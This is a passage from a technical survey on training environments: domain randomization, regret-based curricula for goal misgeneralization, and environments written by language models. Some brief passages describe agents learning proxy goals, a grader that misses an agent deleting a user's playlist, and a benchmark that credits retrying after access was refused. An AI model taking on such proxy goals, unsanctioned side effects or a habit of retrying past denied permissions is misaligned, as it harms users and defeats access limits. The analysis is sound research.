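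Narrowing a randomization range to fit recorded data is desirable for one robot in one unchanging place. If the recordings come from a dry floor with a friction of 0.7, the fitted range closes in on 0.7, and the robot learns to walk at a speed suited to that friction and will fall on a wet floor. A range can represent uncertainty about one environment or real variation between environments, and more data from the dry floor reduces only the uncertainty.

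#### Widening ranges with success

Automatic domain randomization needs no real data and starts from a single setting. The training code repeatedly puts one parameter at the edge of its current range and measures how the policy does there. The range widens if performance is above an upper threshold and narrows if it is below a lower one.

Suppose the robot without a friction sensor starts on floors with a friction of 1.0, and the lower limit drops as long as the robot stays upright at that limit. At first, the speed with the best average return drops along with the limit. Once the limit passes 0.5, that speed stays at 0.5, so the robot falls at the limit and the range stops widening. If real floors have friction as low as 0.3, the robot never trains on the most slippery ones. A robot that can sense friction would stay upright at every limit, so its range could grow all the way to 0. The final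 range depends on what the policy can handle, and it may be wider or narrower than the range the policy will meet in use.

Unsupervised environment design uses plain domain randomization as a baseline in maze experiments, and also lets the agent's progress influence which levels it sees.

#### Asking a language model

A language model can also propose the randomization ranges, as in DrEureka, a 2024 system that uses one to write both the ranges and the reward function. He and Xu report that its designs matched those of human engineers and trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no hand-tuned design existed. They consider it an open question whether this extends to safety-critical choices. One concern is that if the model misinterprets the task, it can make the same mistake in both the reward and the distribution, and comparing them won't reveal it.

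### Randomization for language agents that use tools

Language models that call tools, such as a search function or a database, face a similar gap between clean training tasks and messy use. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered 199 tasks from existing tests in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure, and tested 21 models.

- Typos and reworded requests lowered accuracy by less than 5%.
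- Misleading tool descriptions and names, including claims about a tool's cost or response time, lowered it by roughly 40%.
- Errors returned by the first tool call, such as a timeout, lowered it by roughly 30%.

Another group of changes added confusing tools, such as a second tool with the same name as the correct one. Larger models didn't reliably do better.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using the code from an existing recipe but replacing its 4,000 clean training tasks with altered ones. They left out tool errors, which need a live environment. The new model recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the original had lost to misleading descriptions and about 27% of what it had lost to tool errors, even though it had never trained on tool errors. Its accuracy on clean tasks was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for the original, a difference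 well within the 6.5-point margin of error.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more likely to try again after an error. That would be useful after a timeout, but their test also includes errors that mean the service has refused access, and it gives full credit to a model that calls the correct tool again. A training distribution that included those cases would specify a refusal as another variation that shouldn't change the outcome. That is appropriate when a login has expired, but not when the agent has no permission to use the tool.

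When the tool descriptions are altered, only the original tool counts as correct, so a model learns to ignore claims that another tool is cheaper or faster. This is right when the other tool can't do the job. But if the training tasks never include a cheaper tool that can, the model has no reason to learn to save its user money.

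## Environment distributions that adapt to the agent

A level generator or a table of ranges gives the same mix of levels however the agent changes. Automatic domain randomization adapts the mix slightly by widening its ranges when the policy does well. In unsupervised environment design, people specify which levels are possible, and an algorithm decides how often the agent trains on each, changing the mix as the agent learns. "Unsupervised" means only that nobody picks the levels by hand, since people still write the reward.

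In the notation used for the maze, people supply the set of levels $\Theta$ and the reward $R$, and the algorithm supplies the distribution $\Lambda$. It needs a rule for choosing, and Dennis and colleagues take theirs from decision theory, which asks how to act without knowing how likely each outcome is. Laplace's answer was to treat every possibility as equally likely, which for levels gives plain domain randomization. Wald's was to prepare for the worst outcome, and Savage's was to prepare for the greatest regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the return it misses there:

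$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

### Why regret instead of low return

Suppose a mouse always heads for the top left corner of its maze, whether or not the cheese is there. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does as follows in three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
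|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 3 steps away | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that selects mazes with low returns would not favor the second maze over the third, where the cheese is walled off, even though the mouse can learn only from the second. Once the mouse has learned to fetch the cheese in the second maze, the third has the lowest return, so the algorithm would keep choosing it. An algorithm that selects for high regret would choose the second maze from the start, because it is the only one where the mouse could get a higher return.

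Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the low-return rule in mazes like these. Under most training mixes, about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from their ordinary corner-cheese generator. The mice trained this way did badly even with the cheese in its usual place. Dennis and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated hopping robot. They trained an adversary to lower the robot's return by pushing on its joints, and it eventually pushed so hard that the return fell to zero and stayed there.

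### PAIRED: an adversary and two agents

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the agent that people want to use, the antagonist is a rival that plays the same levels, and the adversary builds the levels. One round in their maze experiments goes as follows:

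1. The adversary builds a maze one item at a time, placing the agent's starting square, then the goal, then the obstacles.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.5.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.

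The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. It often does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, since a short route gives the antagonist a higher return. As the protagonist masters easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes drawn by hand. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against a low-return adversary in 10%, and agents trained with plain randomization in none. In Maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials, and the other two groups never did. These tests measure whether an agent can find its way through long corridors and were not designed to separate the intended goal from a proxy.

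PAIRED's regret estimate could miss proxy goals. If the antagonist also learns to head for the corner, both agents score zero when the cheese is elsewhere. The estimated regret is then zero, as in an impossible maze, although the true regret is high. The adversary is not rewarded for moving the cheese away from the corner until the antagonist finds it at least occasionally.

### Keeping good levels and editing them

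Building mazes from scratch is a hard learning problem in itself. Robust prioritized level replay avoids it by searching through levels from an ordinary generator and keeping the useful ones in a buffer, a stored list of fixed size. It alternates between two kinds of step:

- In a search step, it draws new levels from the generator, runs the current policy in them and estimates the regret. Levels with high estimates replace those with low ones in the buffer. The policy does not train on the new levels yet.
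- In a replay step, it draws levels from the buffer, favoring high regret, trains the policy on them and updates their estimates.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds an editing step to level replay. After training on some levels from the buffer, it makes altered copies, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps those with high regret. It can therefore make variations on a useful maze it already has, instead of relying on the generator to produce another.

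Both methods also need a regret estimate, but neither has an antagonist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two ways to compute one. The practical way is to subtract the current policy's average return from the highest return any run has achieved in that level. The other uses the true best return, found by solving each maze with a shortest-path algorithm. This requires a solver for the task, which is easy to write for small mazes but unrealistic for most real problems.

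### A guarantee for every mix of levels

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns policies that come close to the minimax-regret optimum. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every distribution } \Lambda \text{ over } \Theta$$

In words, the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return under any deployment distribution over the given levels.

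The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$, however the levels are weighted.

The corner-seeking mouse described earlier failed in 10 of 1,000 mazes but still passed ordinary training, which had a tolerance of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, its regret in each of those 10 mazes is 1. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore puts all the probability on them. The mouse's average return is then zero, which creates strong training pressure to change its behavior.

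Suppose the mouse then learns to fetch the cheese from the left half of the maze but still runs to the corner when the cheese is on the right. The adversary shifts to mazes with the cheese on the right. The mouse meets the minimax standard only when its regret is at most 0.01 in every maze in the set. It then averages at least 0.99 no matter how many deployment mazes have displaced cheese.

The same tolerance is much stricter here than in ordinary training, because minimax regret limits the loss in every level instead of the average loss. A mouse with a 1% chance of getting lost in any maze passes. A mouse that always gets lost in the same ten mazes also averages 0.99, but it fails because its largest regret is 1. The theorem assumes a policy that meets this condition, so nearly all the difficulty is in training one. The condition can't be relaxed, though, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues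 also prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under all possible distributions must satisfy it.

### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

To find out how close current methods come, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze environments, each with a tempting proxy goal.

| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
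| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on one square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

The share of distinguishing levels in the training generator ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All agents trained on the true reward, and the final test used only distinguishing levels.

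Plain randomization produced misgeneralizing agents until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents were still skilled. They did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

Regret-based methods mostly succeeded at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced cheese-seeking mice at a 1% share, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods.

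A rough count from the published settings suggests why level replay alone has difficulty when distinguishing mazes are rare. In the two cheese environments, one run of level replay evaluates about three million new mazes. If 1% of them are distinguishing, the run finds about 30,000, enough to fill the 4,096-level buffer several times. If only 0.001% are, it finds about 30. ACCEL can generate many similar mazes from those 30.

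Regret-based training took about twice as long as plain randomization on the same hardware, because running the policy in new levels takes time even when it doesn't train on them. Training longer with plain randomization did not make it perform as well as the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, plain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

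#### No universal threshold

Abdel Sadek and colleagues read the original CoinRun study as showing that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the problem. This was the smallest nonzero share tested, so CoinRun's threshold may be lower. Even 2% is well below the 10% that plain randomization needed in two of the mazes.

The threshold also depends on how the agent observes the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation was a stack of grids, with one marking the cheese and six marking the dish. The researchers repeated the dish to make it easier to learn than the cheese. With only one grid for the dish, plain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. A percentage that is safe in one environment therefore may not be safe in another.

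#### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization in Keys and Chests. The estimate depends on the best return any run has achieved in a level. Distinguishing levels in this environment have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to score well in them by luck. If no run has opened the chests quickly, the level's estimated regret is low even though a better return is possible. ACCEL then fills its buffer with edited copies of the wrong levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage here.

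The regret estimate is least reliable where the agent has never shown the intended behavior. Regret shows up in the estimate if the agent occasionally reaches the cheese by chance, but not if it always pursues a proxy goal.

Average scores can also hide specific cases where an agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse per method in a single maze, with the cheese placed in each of 122 positions. Mice trained with better methods collected the cheese from more positions, but some mice failed when it was on certain isolated squares.

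### What people still have to write

Theorem 2's guarantee covers every distribution over the given levels but does not extend to other levels. For example, Scenic 2 could not place a vacuum-cleaning robot under a table, so a robot trained on rooms from Scenic 2 would have no guarantee about its performance there, no matter how an algorithm chose among the rooms.

The edits are part of the specification too. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the starting square but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. But whoever includes moving the cheese as a possible edit has already recognized that its position should vary, although they don't need to know that the agent has learned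 to go to the corner.

The reward has to be right in rare levels as well, and adaptive training makes mistakes there more harmful. If Alice's robot in Lavaland hesitated at the lava, it would have high regret under her reward, since driving straight through would earn more. An adversary would select those maps, and training on them would remove the hesitation. With a fixed generator that rarely produced lava, the mistake might have had little effect on the policy.

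### When a curriculum changes the odds

When a feature is hidden from the agent, the best policy depends on how often each of its possible values occurs, and a curriculum that favors difficult levels changes those frequencies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this "curriculum-induced covariate shift" in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

They demonstrate it with a task built on MiniHack. The agent kicks its way through the locked doors of up to eight rooms, then has to eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, for a reward of 3, and the banana in the other 30%, for a reward of 10. Always eating the banana is the better choice because it earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

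Level replay has trouble converging. If the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so the buffer fills with apple levels and the agent switches to apples. Its regret is then 10 in banana levels, and the buffer fills with those. In the experiment, the mix of levels did swing back and forth, and ordinary level replay did worst of the methods compared.

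The problem would remain even if training converged. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret eats the banana with probability 10/13 (about 77%), so its expected regret is 2.31 in both kinds of level. This probability doesn't depend on how common each kind is. With the apple correct in 70% of levels, the policy earns 2.79 instead of 3.0. If the apple were correct in 99% of levels, the policy would earn 0.76, while always eating the apple would earn 2.97.

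Theorem 2 also weakens when part of the level is hidden. Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 2.31 in the fruit levels, so reducing a regret of up to 2.31 in any other level doesn't improve the minimax objective, even where the agent can see everything it needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this gap to the bound and point to refined versions of the objective that could address it.

#### Restoring the true frequencies

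The remedy in the fruit task is to let the algorithm choose the number and layout of the rooms, but always draw the fruit with its true probabilities. The agent still gets a curriculum in crossing rooms and learns to make the right choice at the end.

This works less well when the hidden feature matters throughout the episode. Jiang and colleagues' second task is a racing simulator in which patches of the road have black ice that the driver can't see. Ice is rare on most tracks, with an average of about 6% of the surface. Drawing it only at the true rate would give the agent little practice at recovering from a skid. Their method, SAMPLR, separates the situations in which the agent practices from the odds it learns:

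1. Level replay chooses tracks by regret, including unusually icy ones.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed.
3. It redraws the ice using the true frequencies and what the drive so far has revealed about this track.
4. The agent's action takes effect in the second simulator, and the agent learns from the outcome there.

So the agent trains in more of the difficult situations, but the chance of ice ahead is realistic in each one. Jiang and colleagues tested the drivers on Formula 1 tracks. The figures are average returns with standard errors over ten training runs.

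| Ice on the test tracks | Plain randomization | Level replay | Level replay, ice at true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

SAMPLR matched the best alternative under realistic conditions and did much better on very icy tracks.

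Ordinary level replay gave the agent less ice than plain randomization did. This was surprising, because one would expect a curriculum of hard levels to contain too much ice and produce a timid driver. Jiang and colleagues think the bias arises because returns are higher on dry tracks, so the agent can miss out on more return there. An author correcting for the bias by hand could easily have removed ice when more was needed.

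SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be set to any state and the true frequencies of the hidden features. An algorithm can therefore choose the distribution of features the agent can observe, such as the position of visible cheese, but someone still has to find out how common the hidden features are.

### Does the training converge?

The guarantees for PAIRED and level replay hold only if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Two neural networks training against each other are not guaranteed to reach one.

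Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the first convergence proof for this kind of training. They replace the level-building network with a simple list of probabilities $y_i$, one for each of $N$ fixed levels, and solve

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{y}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, G^R(\pi;\theta_i) + \eta H(y)$$

The adversary raises the probability of high-regret levels. The last term, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $\eta$ is its weight, rewards the adversary for spreading probability across levels instead of putting it all on one. It also gives the adversary's problem a unique optimum. If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, the method provably finds a policy that small changes can't noticeably improve.

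This falls short of Theorem 2, which requires a policy close to the best of all policies. The proof doesn't rule out that a corner-seeking mouse's policy is one of those that small changes don't improve. The version that Monette and colleagues ran also departs from the proof's assumptions. In most environments, for instance, it replaces low-scoring levels during training. On MiniGrid mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, it clearly beat the other methods on the hardest solvable levels.

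On the harder XLand-MiniGrid, it improved on earlier methods only when regret was replaced with a score called learnability. A level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent solves it. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. Learnability is a sensible way to pick levels of medium difficulty, and it doesn't require knowing the best possible return. But a mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze scores 0, the same as an impossible one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability as a protection against goal misgeneralization. The convergence proof doesn't cover learnability either.

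### Choosing the task along with the level

Most of this research keeps one task and varies the level. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) let the algorithm choose both. Their method, ATLAS, represents each task as a reward machine, a small flowchart of events that lead to a reward. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves to its next state when the agent faces a ball, then gives a reward of 1 when the agent faces a red square. The agent receives the flowchart along with its view of the grid. Because the agent can observe its task, changing how often each task appears doesn't create the bias that hidden ice or fruit does, a point Jiang and colleagues make about observable goals in general.

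Only 2.7% of random pairs of tasks and levels were solvable, since a task may, for example, require a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. The ATLAS versions of level replay and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers with solvable pairs, until nearly 100% of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained with these methods did far better on 150 problems designed by hand. One version of ACCEL began with a single room, one object and a one-step task, and still reached strong results by editing tasks and levels together.

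Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then changed the generator so that tasks could mention only objects in the level. This raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%, and plain randomization then matched the adaptive methods, with all of them solving about 92% of the test problems. Most of the adaptive methods' advantage had evidently come from filtering out impossible pairs, which the new constraint did nearly as well. This explanation doesn't apply to the cheese mazes, where most levels were solvable from the start and the problem was that few were informative.

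All these methods assume that new levels are easy to produce. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) consider the case in which an agent can train in only a limited number of environments. A second agent, the teacher, uses the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels to pick the next training environment. The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Because each choice requires a period of student training, a generative model supplies additional, artificial examples of how students progress. Li and colleagues report better results than PAIRED and ACCEL with fewer training environments. They draw the evaluation levels at random from parameter ranges, so the teacher's reward depends heavily on how those ranges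 are set. For example, if the cheese is in the corner in every evaluation maze, the teacher gets no reward for correcting a mouse that only ever runs to the corner.

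## How language models write environments and task generators

The adaptive methods described so far choose among levels that an existing generator can produce. A language model can write new generators, because most environments are ordinary code. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this symbolic synthesis in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They contrast it with neural synthesis, in which a neural network serves as the environment and generates each observation as the agent acts. They describe a shift in symbolic synthesis from environments built around existing tasks, to ones based on the real world, to ones that a language model writes from scratch.

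### From a request to a training run

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A person supplies a request, such as a description of a game, or a few seed examples.
2. A language model turns it into one or more task descriptions.
3. The model writes the environment's code.
4. The model or a person writes the reward, often as a verifier.
5. A program runs the code, sends any error messages back to the model for repair, and discards what still fails.
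6. Reinforcement learning trains an agent in the environments that are left.
7. In some systems, the agent's results go into the prompt for the next batch.

Together, these steps define an environment distribution that appears in no file. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$, and $P(\theta\mid c)$ the probability that the program then produces level $\theta$. If training draws evenly from the programs that pass the checks, then

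$$\Lambda(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{c\ \text{passes}} P(c)\,P(\theta\mid c)}{\sum_{c\ \text{passes}} P(c)}$$

The checks discard failed programs and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as Scenic's `require` does with scenes. Suppose a model writes simple and complicated obstacle courses equally often, and 90% of the simple ones run without errors but only 30% of the complicated ones do. Three quarters of the programs left for training are then simple, although no one specified that proportion. Repairing failed programs instead of discarding them reduces this shift.

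### Obstacle courses for a four-legged robot

*Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Eurekaverse, which uses GPT-4o to write Python functions that generate obstacle courses for a dog-sized robot. Each function sets the ground height every 5 cm on a 12 by 4 m strip and places eight points for the robot to reach in order. It takes a difficulty from 0 to 1 and can make random choices, so one function can produce many courses. People wrote the reward, which is the same for every course.

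The prompt includes a sample course of platforms above a pit one meter deep. According to a comment in its code, without the pit the robot could climb down and back up instead of jumping. The reward counts progress toward the next point whether the robot jumps or climbs, so the pit makes jumping part of the task.

In each round, eight copies of the policy train separately, each on ten courses. The system then tests all eight on every course generated so far and usually keeps the best one for the next round. GPT-4o revises that policy's courses using statistics on the robot's performance. The new course should be harder if the robot reached more than 80% of the points and easier if it reached less than 20%. Otherwise, GPT-4o keeps the difficulty and changes the obstacles. Five rounds took about 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $15 in model use.

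On 20 simulated test courses, the final policy reached nearly two more of the eight points than one trained on human-designed courses, and it came close to a policy trained directly on the test courses. Training only on the first or the last round's courses gave worse results, as did training on a set generated for maximum variety. A version that always asked for harder courses without reporting how the robot had done also gave worse results, so the feedback was important.

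The real robot jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. The policy trained on the human-designed courses generally did worse, and it damaged the robot on a ramp. But those courses came from earlier work with a robot whose motors were about 40% stronger, so they may not have suited this one.

Eurekaverse trains policies on generated courses and also picks the best policy by its results on them, so neither training nor selection covers a kind of obstacle that GPT-4o never writes. Some kinds can't be written at all because the format stores only one height per point. No course can contain a tunnel, for example, so a robot isn't penalized for never learning to crouch. Scenic 2 had a similar gap with its robot vacuum and table.

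### Choosing tasks for novelty

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let the model choose the tasks as well. Their system starts from three task descriptions and keeps an archive of the tasks its agents have learned or failed to learn. It gives the model a few similar tasks from the archive, and the model proposes a new one. The model then writes the simulated world, the reward, the rule for ending an episode and a separate test for success. The system uses a second prompt to compare the new task with its nearest neighbors in the archive, and rejects the task if it isn't interesting enough.

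The agent is a simulated R2-D2 with six actions, and training on each new task starts from the policy for the most similar task already learned. After agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the language model combined the two, and an agent learned the combined task too. After an agent failed to push a box on a moving platform, the model left the box out of later platform tasks. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6.

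When an agent fails, the model may simplify the world or change the reward before the agent tries again, so the agent can master a different task from the one first described. The success test offers some protection because training doesn't optimize it directly. But the same model writes this test, whose results matched human judgments in only 72.7% of cases.

The filter for interesting tasks is also a questionable guide when it matters which goal an agent learns. Faldor and colleagues give kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions as an example of environments that are learnable but not meaningful. But moving the goal distinguishes an agent that aims for it from one that always kicks in the same direction, so these levels could be the most informative ones in the training set, even if a person might find a thousand of them dull. The issue didn't arise in their experiments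 because they trained one specialist per task and did not study how well it generalized.

### Games from a short description

With *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a researcher describes a game in a few sentences and a language model writes it as a single JavaScript file that people can play in a browser and agents can train on. The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to recreate 8 Atari and 16 Procgen games. Their software runs the files without a browser, fast enough to train agents at over a million decisions per second on a machine with four GPUs.

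An automatic check confirms that each game works with standard training code and that playing the same random actions twice produces identical images. All the games passed at the first attempt, whereas Liang and colleagues report only that more than half of their generated courses passed. The checks are different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits with models having become much better at writing such code since 2024. A game can also pass without being the one somebody asked for, so a person plays it and describes any corrections in plain language.

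The reward in PlayTrain is the change in the game's score, so a model that writes the scoring rules and the level generator writes both the reward and the levels. One of the recreated games is CoinRun, where agents learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Anyone training on the new version has reason to check the file for where it puts the coin.

If an environment always puts the coin in the same place, a single prompt to a language model can probably change that. Truong and colleagues produced game variants this way, including Breakout with three balls and a version of Frostbite with the same rules but a jungle setting instead of an arctic one. They trained separate agents on the originals and the variants. Running an agent trained on the original game in a variant would be an easy way to check what it had learned.

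Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025), in *OCTAX*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write games in a much less familiar language, the assembly code of CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s. Their prompt included tutorials and sample programs, and a compiler sent errors back to the model until the code worked. The model then wrote functions that read the virtual machine's memory to find the score and detect the end of the game.

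The model was asked to write a shooting game that ends after "a fixed number of targets", but wasn't told the number. The best possible return was 10, so the model evidently chose ten targets worth a point each. It then wrote a version with a time limit and another in which the targets also moved. Trained agents scored 10, 9 and 8 on the three versions, so the difficulty increased as intended, at least for this game.

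Radji and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving GPT-4o-mini the code of 21 existing games and asking how each one keeps score and when it ends. Its answers matched the researchers' own scoring functions in 57% of games but their ending rules in only 19%. The model was small and could not run or debug anything, so current models would probably do better. Mistakes about endings are serious because, as in MiniHack's apple and dagger example, the ending rule can change the best policy while every reward stays the same.

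### A music service, from name to reward

Agent World Model is a pipeline that writes software for tool-using language agents to practice on. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it with GPT-5 to produce 1,000 environments, including an imitation of Spotify, for about 57 cents each. Each environment has a database and ten tasks.

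Wang and colleagues first had GPT-5 generate scenarios by expanding a list of 100 popular websites into 1,000 websites and apps. They excluded services such as news sites, whose content a model can't fake convincingly. They allowed music services because playlists and libraries are easy to fake, even though audio isn't.

GPT-5 then wrote the ten tasks. One is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The tasks required 25 database tables, including users, artists, tracks and playlists. Next, GPT-5 filled the tables with sample data, which had to include the song and the playlist so that the agent could complete the task.

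After that came the tools, which are the only way for the agent to read or change the database. This environment has 45, for actions such as searching for artists or creating a playlist, and about 2,400 lines of code. Finally, GPT-5 wrote verification code for each task. In simplified form, the central test for the playlist task is:

```
before = songs in "Driving Vibes" when the agent started
after  = songs in "Driving Vibes" when it stopped
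added  = "Blinding Lights" is in after but not in before
```

GPT-5 also acts as a judge. It reads this result and a record of what the agent did, then gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for partial completion and 0 otherwise. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

#### What training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments. In a full run of 96 steps with 64 tasks per step, each task came up about twice on average, with 16 attempts each time. Keeping repetition this low is probably good, because each environment always restarts with the same data, and with many more repetitions a model could memorize where things are.

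They tested the models on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, a broad test of calling functions; τ²-bench, which involves conversations with customers; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. These are the success rates for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| Same tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the tools | 52.5% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
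| EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 coded environments | 36.8% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| Agent World Model | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |

The other two sizes also improved on all three tests, although the smallest gained only half a percentage point on MCP-Universe. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench at both sizes tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler may overlap with that benchmark.

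The gains on BFCLv3 came mostly from easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 53.6% to 80.3% on tasks needing the fewest tool calls, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on those needing the most. Part of the improvement could also come from familiarity with the interface, because all the tests required models to list and call tools through the same two functions used in training. Familiarity can't explain all of it, though, because training with simulated tools used the same tasks and toolsets and didn't help a model of this size on BFCLv3.

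Wang and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding success. The smallest model scored 54.9% on BFCLv3 before training. It scored 51.9% after training with a judge that saw only the agent's actions, 55.7% with verification code alone, and 64.5% with both. Training on a large set of varied tasks therefore raised this score by more than one percentage point only when the reward combined the judge and the code.

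### When the model writes a scenario program

Language models have also written Scenic programs, including those based on collision reports in Chang and colleagues' benchmark. Each report describes a single crash, so the model has to add the information needed to turn it into a distribution. If a report gives a car's speed as 12 m/s, the model could write `Range(10, 14)` or `Range(5, 20)`, and nothing in the report determines which is right. Both ranges include the reported speed, but half the scenes from the first program have a speed within 1 m/s of it, compared with 13% from the second.

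A dedicated language makes a choice like this easy to find, since a reviewer can read a short Scenic program in a minute, but not 2,400 lines of Python. Scenic also suits language models that are poor at geometry, because the model can write `require` followed by a condition, and the sampler finds positions that satisfy it.

The main disadvantage is that models are trained on far less Scenic than Python or JavaScript. Radji and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by putting tutorials in the prompt. Truong and colleagues avoided such a shortage by choosing JavaScript, partly because models write it well.

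Changes between versions could cause subtler errors. If a model that has mostly seen Scenic 2 leaves out the word `new`, an automatic repair step can add it and make the program run in Scenic 3. But Scenic 3 no longer keeps other cars in view by default, so the repaired program may place them out of sight.

### What the model decides without being asked

The choice of ten targets in the shooting game was harmless, and a generated environment contains hundreds of similar choices. The model makes some of them, and the people who wrote its prompt make others. These choices are easy to miss because they don't appear in the request.

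#### Layout

Liang and colleagues present a course that GPT-4o described as ramps to climb and descend. In the code, however, each upward ramp ends at an edge, and the next ramp starts at ground level and slopes down into a trench. At a difficulty of 0.2, the robot climbs 18 cm, drops 18 cm, walks down another 18 cm and then faces a step up. These heights are well within the limits that the automatic checks enforce, so the checks would accept the trench. The same program also crashes at higher difficulties because its seven ramps no longer fit on the course, and the checks would catch that mistake.

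#### Success

The verification code for the Spotify task checks only one playlist, so it returns the same result whether or not an agent that adds the song also deletes a different playlist. The judge might notice the deletion in the record of the agent's actions, but its instructions define completion by the required steps and don't mention side effects. The model that wrote the code had to choose which database rows to compare and chose the ones mentioned in the task, so the code ignores the deletion even though nobody decided to allow it.

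#### Feasibility

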